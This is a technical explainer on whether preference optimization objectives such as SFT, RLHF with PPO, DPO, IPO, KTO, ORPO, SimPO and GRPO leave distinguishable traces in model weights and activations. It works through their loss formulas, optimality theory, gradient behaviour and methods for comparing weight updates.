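# Do different preference optimization objectives leave distinguishable fingerprints in model internals?

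## What are the training objectives, and what would a fingerprint be?

Preference optimization methods train a language model on judgments about which answers are better. Developers use them, along with the older method of imitating good answers, to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The methods differ in their objective, meaning the loss or reward that training optimizes. Assistants trained from the same model on the same examples, but with different objectives, can behave much alike and may still work differently inside. An objective's fingerprint would be a consistent internal difference that distinguishes models trained with it from models trained with other objectives.

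### From base model to assistant

A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since the internet contains both kinds of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described three steps for turning GPT-3, then OpenAI's base model, into an assistant. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers for each prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, was trained to predict their preferences. Finally, the model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The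 contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The target behavior is what the examples or rewards teach, and it can vary while the objective stays the same. For example, a developer can use the same loss to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to comply with them.

### The objectives and their formulas

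In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a preference pair, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, usually over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Some objectives also penalize the model for departing from a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a copy of the model made before this training begins.

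Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a high probability for every token of the example answer. The formula has no term for bad answers, so training can make them more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model on only the preferred answers from a public dialogue dataset, and the probability of the rejected answers also rose.

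Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a score in place of the example answer. It first fits a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a language model with a single number as its output and with weights $\phi$. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. The reward model's loss is then

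$$\mathcal{L}_{R}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

and the language model trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the trained and reference models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was fitted on, and without the penalty the trained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

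Developers usually optimize this quantity with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO samples answers and estimates an advantage $A_t$ for each token $t$, which measures how much better things went after that token than the model's average at that point. It then minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(q_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(q_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

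$q_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to within $\epsilon$ of 1, which removes the incentive to move a probability far in a single step. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward token by token. For the models they named InstructGPT, they also added a term that rewards predicting ordinary pretraining text. "RLHF" therefore refers to more than one exact objective.

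Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, the reward of an answer equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, where the prompt-only quantity cancels. Let $r_\theta(y)$, the log-ratio, stand for $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at answer $y$, and let $g=r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l)$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the two answers. The loss is then

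$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta g)\big]$$

DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the reference model. Pairs that the model still misranks get the most weight in the gradient. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds, which is one reason to doubt that they leave different fingerprints.

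Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the same gap and gives it a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(g-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^{2}\Big]$$

The constant $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is exactly $1/(2\tau)$ and rises if the gap grows further. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's should be $e^5$, or about 148, times its value under the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed the loss so that the pull toward the reference model remains effective even when one answer wins every comparison.

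Four more objectives appear often in comparisons. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues, works without a reference model and adds a penalty to SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\lambda\log\Big(1+\frac{o_l}{o_w}\Big)\Big],\qquad o=\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer. In the second, $o_w$ and $o_l$ are the odds of the preferred and rejected answers, $P$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty (0.1 to 0.25 in the ORPO paper's larger runs). ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and to give it higher odds than the rejected one.

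Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which *KTO* (2024) derives from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses, does without pairs. Each answer carries only a label, good or bad:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

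Here $r_\theta$ is again the log-ratio, now for the answer being scored, and $z_0$ is an estimate of the model's KL divergence from the reference model. The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for good answers and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones. The KTO loss falls as $r_\theta$ rises above $z_0$ for good answers and drops below it for bad ones.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model from DPO and corrects for length. It replaces the log-ratio with $a(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$, the average log-probability per token:

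$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

SimPO trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a margin of $\gamma$. DPO does not ensure this. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs, because DPO scores each answer by how much its probability has changed from the reference model's.

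Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method like PPO. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes how the model samples a group of answers to one prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. GRPO reinforces answers that score above this mean, so it does not need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate advantages.

### Who supplies the labels, and who writes the answers

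Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge with another language model, which may compare answers directly or apply a list of written principles. The formulas above don't change, since $y_w$ is still the preferred answer whoever preferred it. The same holds outside reinforcement learning. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that most modern DPO uses labels from a strong model. An AI judge can still change the outcome, because its biases enter through the data. Song lists preferences for long answers, for the answer in first position and for answers from the judge's own model family. Differences between the internals of an RLHF model and an RLAIF model are therefore evidence about the labels, not about the loss.

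Another distinction is where the answers come from. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it samples during training, and offline when it learns from a fixed set. In their standard forms, the objectives divide as follows.

| Objective | What one training example contains | Answers | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | a prompt and a good answer | fixed set | no |
| RLHF with PPO | a prompt, a sampled answer and its score | sampled in training | yes |
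| DPO, IPO | a prompt, a preferred and a rejected answer | fixed set | yes |
| KTO | a prompt and one answer, good or bad | fixed set | yes |
| ORPO, SimPO | a prompt, a preferred and a rejected answer | fixed set | no |
| GRPO | a prompt and a group of scored samples | sampled in training | yes |

The usual comparison of RLHF with DPO therefore changes both the loss and the answers the model trains on. These can be varied separately. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews online variants of DPO, and *KTO* tests an offline version of PPO, which applies PPO's clipped loss to a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. Judged by GPT-4, this simplified PPO did as well as DPO on every model tested except the 30-billion-parameter Llama.

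Some set-ups fall in between. In one, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five answers per prompt, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the best and worst as a pair. These answers resemble what the model would write at the start of training, but they stay fixed as the model changes.

### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head computes how much to take from each earlier position and adds a transformed copy of that information to the current position's vector. The MLP computes its contribution to each position from that position's vector alone.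 After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

A fingerprint could appear in a model's weights or in its activations. The weights are the entries of the matrices inside the attention heads and MLP layers. They change during training and are then the same for every prompt. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the values the network computes for a particular prompt. Researchers can compare weights without any prompts, but a comparison of activations holds only for the prompts they chose. The two comparisons can also disagree, because a large change to a matrix has little effect if it acts on directions that are rarely active on real text.

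The weight update, $\Delta W$, is the trained weights minus the starting weights. In full fine-tuning, every entry of $\Delta W$ can change freely. Many experiments instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts each update to a product of two small matrices, $\Delta W=BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers rather than 16.8 million. This restriction determines part of the structure of $\Delta W$ whatever the objective, so a pattern that researchers find in LoRA updates may be missing after full fine-tuning.

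### Three tests for a fingerprint

Any two training runs end with different weights, so a difference between a DPO model and an SFT model means little by itself. To count as a fingerprint, the difference has to be larger than the noise between runs, be caused by the training objective, and recur in other experiments.

The noise test compares the difference between objectives with run-to-run noise, which is how much models differ when they share an objective and data but not a random seed. The seed fixes the order of the examples, the initial values of the LoRA matrices and, in on-policy training, the answers the model samples. Measuring the noise takes several runs per objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran each setting ten times when they compared DPO with IPO, but on toy problems with three possible answers. With a language model, each repeat requires another full training run.

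The cause test is whether the objective produced the difference, rather than something that changed along with it. The most obvious alternative cause is the data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The PPO prompts came only from users of OpenAI's interface, while the other two sets also included prompts written by contractors. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the ideal solution under IPO depends on how the answers were sampled, as well as on the preferences and the reference model, so even two runs with the same IPO loss can be heading for different models. Lambert holds that the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the base model and the data. If that is right, a small uncontrolled difference in data could easily outweigh the effect of the loss.

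The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is harder to control than the data. According to *KTO*, performance depends on it more than on any other setting, and the best value for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best value for DPO. Suppose a team trains one starting model with DPO at a learning rate of 0.0000005 and with KTO at 0.000005, on the same prompts and answers, with five seeds each. The weight updates in the middle MLP layers are four times as large under KTO, while runs with the same objective differ by only a few percent, so the difference easily passes the noise test. The team then repeats DPO at KTO's learning rate, and the DPO updates grow to the same size. The difference therefore fails the cause test, because the learning rate caused it.

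Training with each objective at several learning rates is more convincing than using the same rate for both. Researchers can then check whether the difference remains between models that have moved equally far from their starting point or that perform equally well. A single shared rate suits one objective badly, so the comparison becomes partly one between a well-trained and a poorly trained model.

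The recurrence test requires the same difference to appear in other base models and on other data. Behavioral differences do not always recur in this way. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems, Meng and colleagues found DPO ahead of ORPO by 10.4% to 7.0% when they started from a Mistral model with SFT on open data. When they started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model and used answers it had written, ORPO led by 20.8% to 16.3%. Differences can also depend on model size. *KTO* compared DPO and offline PPO with two objectives of a different mathematical type on models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, and the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion and above. Internal differences may be more stable than these differences in output quality, but an experiment on one small model cannot show that.

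### Parallel and sequential designs

In a parallel design, researchers train several models from the same starting model, each with a different objective. In a sequential design, they compare successive checkpoints of one pipeline, typically SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Sequential comparisons take little effort when a developer publishes its intermediate checkpoints, and they reflect how real assistants are trained. Lambert's recent examples include the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which went through DPO after SFT, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which had a round of DPO before a final pass of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks.

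A sequential design cannot separate the effect of an objective from the effect of its place in the order. If the DPO stage changes a model less than the SFT stage did, the DPO loss may be gentler, or SFT may have left little to change. *KTO* notes one such order effect. When a model has already had SFT on the good answers, its estimated divergence from the reference model soon falls to almost zero in the KTO stage. The data usually change between stages as well. One remedy is a control run that continues plain SFT from the SFT checkpoint, using the same prompts and number of steps as the DPO stage. Researchers can then compare the two resulting models, as in a small parallel experiment that starts from a tuned model.

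The weak point of parallel designs is the choice of shared starting model. Hong and colleagues gave their DPO and PPO models a round of SFT first and trained their ORPO models without one. Developers would use the methods this way, but any internal difference between the models mixes the effect of the loss with that of the extra stage. Starting every objective from the base model avoids this, but DPO is ordinarily applied to a model that has had SFT. In *KTO*'s experiments on Llama models, KTO without SFT matched DPO with SFT and clearly beat DPO without it. A shared SFT start is closer to practice, but every model then inherits the marks of SFT. To keep those marks out of the comparison, researchers have to measure each weight update from the SFT checkpoint, not from the base model.

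## Does theory predict that the objectives will produce different models?

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum relies on assumptions, and the two methods could produce different models where those assumptions fail. IPO and SFT have different targets, so for them the question is how much the resulting models should differ.

### Why DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Take one prompt $x$, any reward function $r$ and a policy $\pi$, meaning a set of probabilities over answers. With $r$, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ all taken at the same answer $y$, the quantity that RLHF maximizes is the single average

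$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to minimize then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

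Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The multipliers are then 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

DPO runs this formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

$$r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is therefore $\sigma(\beta g)$, where the gap $g$ is the log-ratio of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$ under $\pi^*$. In the example, labelers should prefer the third answer to the first with probability $\sigma(0.2)$, or about 55%. To match this rate, a model needs a gap of 2, the same as the optimal policy's. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the trained model and fits it to the labels. The DPO loss is the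 reward model's loss with the reward written as $\beta$ times the log-ratio.

Writing the reward in DPO's form doesn't limit which preferences or optimal policies it can represent. Two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent in this sense to one in DPO's form, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

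The proof also requires a policy that can represent any probability distribution over answers, whereas a real network can represent only some. The comparisons must cover the answers well enough to determine their rewards, and both methods must reach their exact optimum.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, as long as the reward model's loss has a finite minimum. The violation instead makes the trained model fit people's preferences less well. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied users who disagree, so that no single reward function describes them all. They measured the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the utility that the trained model delivers. In their setup, DPO and RLHF are equivalent and have the same ratio, which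 can grow exponentially as users' choices become less random. Disagreement among labelers is therefore a concern for both methods, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect them to produce different models.

Even when every condition holds, the proof is about probabilities over answers, and many settings of the weights produce the same probabilities. For example, reordering the neurons of an MLP layer, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, changes the weights but not the outputs. Two runs from the same starting model are unlikely to differ by a reordering, but a network with billions of weights can usually fit a preference dataset in many ways, and the proof does not cover the path training takes to one of them.

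### Answers that the data leave out

Coverage is the condition that real datasets most obviously violate, because they compare only a tiny share of the possible answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three possible answers and one comparison, in which a labeler preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
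|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO optimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained model gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b=0$, for any positive $a$, so the remaining probability can go to $y_3$ without raising the loss. PPO's optimum cannot give $y_3$ any probability, because it scales each response's reference probability in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, which is finite, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that every PPO solution is also a DPO solution, but some DPO solutions are not PPO solutions.

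The example depends heavily on that zero. Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a version without it, in which the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 still minimize the DPO loss, whereas SFT on the preferred answer would give 1, 0 and 0.

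In this version, though, RLHF doesn't exclude the third answer either. That answer's probability depends on its reward model score, and no labeler judged it. With $\beta=0.1$, a score about 0.09 above the preferred answer's would also make RLHF's optimum 0.2, 0 and 0.8. When all reference probabilities are positive, the data constrain both methods equally. The models can still differ, because a reward network and a language model may extrapolate differently to unseen answers.

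RLHF also has a safeguard that DPO lacks, because it measures the KL penalty on answers the model samples during training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the counterexample from Xu and colleagues needs arbitrarily large reward errors and perfectly consistent labelers. Without these assumptions, they prove that DPO and IPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only under global coverage, which means that no possible policy gives any answer more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability, while RLHF with sampling needs this only for policies close to the reference model. Without global coverage, a DPO model can have infinite KL divergence from its reference.

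Xu and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated unseen answers, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on responses sampled from the model. On a summarization task, this hybrid produced better summaries than plain DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. Part of the difference between DPO and RLHF therefore seems to come from sampling rather than from the preference loss.

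IPO has the same weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO both control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but don't keep each probability near its reference value. Both probabilities can therefore fall together. Yin and colleagues tracked answer probabilities while training three coding models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 examples. SFT steadily raised the probability of the preferred answers. Even when it followed SFT, DPO lowered the probability of every type of answer they tracked, and it lowered the probability of rejected answers most.

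Theorists disagree about whether this fall is a flaw. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which a model with limited flexibility extrapolates wrongly to answers outside the dataset and takes probability away from good answers inside it. Song and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the dataset holds only mediocre answers and the model correctly shifts probability to better ones outside it.

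### How hard each objective pushes

Training stops long before any optimum, so the pressure along the way may matter more than the destination. For one preference pair, the gradients with respect to the weights are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=-2\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau}-g\Big)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

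$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$$

Training steps against the gradient, so the factor in front of the brackets, without its minus sign, is the push toward a wider gap. With $\beta=\tau=0.1$ it takes these values:

| Gap $g$ | DPO: push on the gap | IPO: push on the gap | SFT: push on the preferred answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 | 1 |
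| 20 | 0.012 | −30 | 1 |

Only the changes down each column are meaningful, because multiplying a loss by a constant is much like changing the learning rate. DPO's push falls to about three quarters of its initial value at a gap of 5 and about a quarter at 20. At 50 it is 0.0007, which is still positive. IPO's push reaches zero at its target of 5 and then reverses. SFT's push on the preferred answer's log-probability is the same at every gap, and its effect on the weights fades only as the model becomes nearly certain of that answer's tokens.

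At the first step, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so every gap is zero and each objective weights every pair equally. Because DPO and IPO also have the same expression in brackets, their gradients on the same batch point in exactly the same direction. The directions diverge only as some gaps grow faster than others, since DPO keeps widening gaps that are large enough for IPO to start shrinking them.

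Unlike SFT, DPO and IPO subtract the rejected answer's gradient, which cancels whatever the two answers have in common. If both answers open with the same sentence, that sentence has no effect under DPO or IPO, while SFT trains the model on every token of it. SFT should therefore teach the format and style that good and bad answers share, and the pairwise losses should mostly teach what distinguishes them.

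Under PPO, an answer that the model never samples exerts no direct pressure.

Despite these differences, SFT fits into the same mathematical family. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from a different problem: make the model's choices match an expert's, with a KL penalty for departing from the base model. They show that this is equivalent to searching for a reward function and its optimal policy together. They then write the reward as a log-ratio, as in DPO, and measure the mismatch with the expert by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. What remains is

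$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)-\text{terms that do not depend on }\pi\big]$$

and this is the SFT objective. On this view SFT also learns an implicit reward, one that favors the expert's answers. The reference model sits among the constant terms and vanishes from the gradient, so nothing restrains the update. Other measures of mismatch, such as the squared Hellinger distance, keep the reference model in play, so the link to ordinary SFT depends on this particular choice. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller SFT learning rate as a substitute for the missing restraint. In the best case, the win rate after a later DPO stage rose from 15.6% to 21.5%.

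### When labelers always agree

IPO was designed to fix a problem with DPO. If every labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives $y'$ zero probability, no matter how strongly $\beta$ penalizes divergence from the reference model.

Preference datasets often contain unanimous labels even when people disagree, because each pair gets few labels. If 80% of labelers would prefer $y$, three randomly chosen labelers will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO overfits such data, while RLHF is partly protected by accident. Its reward network underfits, never reaching the infinite rewards that unanimous labels imply, and this keeps the final policy near the reference model. Near-unanimous labels could therefore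 produce different DPO and RLHF models from the same data, even though the two objectives have the same ideal solution.

IPO replaces the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. If the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 and labelers always prefer the first, IPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 0.51 at $\tau=10$, 0.62 at $\tau=1$ and 0.99 at $\tau=0.1$. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in every case. In toy experiments with three answers, DPO pushed an answer that won all its comparisons toward 1 and an answer that never won toward 0, however strong the penalty. IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. Developers usually stop DPO training early, and DPO's push weakens as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers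 grows, so experiments with IPO are needed to show how much of this difference carries over to language models.

Unanimous labels also help to settle a newer dispute. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if RLHF's optimal policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer's reward is higher by 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy then raises the log ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by 2. If this log ratio is −5 in the reference model, it is −3 after RLHF, and the policy still favors the rejected answer by about 20 to 1. The paper concludes that in such cases DPO pursues a different objective, a relative improvement over the reference model.

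The derivation above does not need Yang and colleagues' condition. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that the worse answer sometimes wins, DPO's loss is also lowest at −3. The condition identifies when this shared optimum is bad. The two methods differ only when the labels look unanimous, because no finite value then minimizes DPO's loss. However, Yang and colleagues are right that, in practice, the DPO loss can fall throughout training while the model continues to prefer the rejected answers.

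### Which of 33 methods are really different?

DPO has dozens of successors, and many are the same method in different notation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, an algorithm for identifying which ones are equivalent. Opal represents a loss as a margin, the difference between two answers' scores, modified by three operations: adding a term for each answer, multiplying the margin by a weight, and applying a function such as the logistic loss. If the margins come from a single score per answer, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the function preserves order, Opal reduces the loss to a standard form. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample.

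Of the 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms. Ten, including DPO itself, have the same form as DPO. Several of the ten come from game theory and look quite different on paper. The other eight methods do not reduce, and Gaikwad traces them to four mechanisms:

- **Group normalization:** the weight on an answer depends on the other answers in its group, as in GRPO.
- **Pair-dependent weights:** pairs for the same prompt get different weights. KTO does this because it treats answers above and below its reference point differently.
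- **Token-level objectives:** the loss scores each token separately, so no single margin exists for the whole answer.
- **Trajectory-level reinforcement learning:** PPO weights each sampled answer by its own advantage and has no pairs.

A numerical counterexample shows that GRPO does not have DPO's form in the version that subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the two best answers, their advantages are 1 and −1, a margin of 2. With all four in the group, the margin between the same two answers drops to about 0.9. In a method of DPO's form, the margin depends only on the two answers and the prompt, so adding other answers could not change it. The division causes the change, because subtracting the mean alone would give a margin of 0.4 in both groups.

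Gaikwad's verdicts on PPO and the token-level methods are weaker. Opal can't process a loss without pairs, so these methods' place on the list does not prove that they differ from DPO. Some boundaries among the reducible methods are also debatable. SimPO and ORPO share a standard form, although ORPO also contains an SFT term. Gaikwad classifies IPO as order-preserving, although its loss rises again once the margin passes the target.

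The definition of equivalence also limits what we can infer about fingerprints from the classification. Two methods are equivalent if they rank answers the same way and have the same best policy, but their gradients can differ in size. Gaikwad notes that equivalent methods can converge to different weights.

### Predictions about the inside of a model

A few internal differences follow from the formulas. DPO and IPO weight updates should start in the same direction and diverge with longer training, and DPO's should grow larger on pairs with consistent labels. From the first step, SFT updates should point in a different direction, since they include everything that preferred and rejected answers share. DPO and RLHF should differ most on answers far from the preference data, where sampling restrains RLHF. Measuring weight updates can test the first two predictions, but only if the learning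 rate and number of steps do not hide the effect.

The theorems don't predict differences in model internals because they treat a model as a list of probabilities over answers, with no layers, attention heads or features. They give no reason to expect DPO to change late layers more than early ones, to build a new circuit where SFT would adjust an old one, or to store refusal along a different direction. They also don't predict how large any difference would be relative to run-to-run noise. Objectives with different optima could produce nearly identical models after a short training run, and a shared optimum doesn't rule out models that are easy to tell apart.

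## How are two models compared inside, and when is a difference real?

Theory predicts little about model internals, so researchers have to measure them. Each measurement reduces two networks with billions of weights to a few numbers, and every common measurement can exaggerate or hide differences between models. Testing whether a difference exceeds noise also requires an estimate of how far apart two runs with the same objective end up.

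### Comparing weight updates

The simplest measure treats each weight update as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\frac{\langle \Delta W_1,\Delta W_2\rangle}{\|\Delta W_1\|_F\,\|\Delta W_2\|_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose one update has the entries (2, 0, 0, 1) and another has (2, 1, 0, 0). The products sum to 4 and each norm is $\sqrt5$, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Doubling the second update leaves the cosine at 0.8, so researchers should report the norms as well.

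Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. The cosine between two random 4,096 by 4,096 updates is typically about 0.0002 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.05 is small but far above chance. A low cosine does not show that the objectives differ, because a new seed or learning rate can also greatly change a LoRA update's direction, as Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*.

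With LoRA, researchers have to multiply the two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, before comparing updates. The same update can be factored in infinitely many ways, because $BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $R$. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) warns that cosine similarities between separate factors can mislead, and compares the subspaces the factors span instead.

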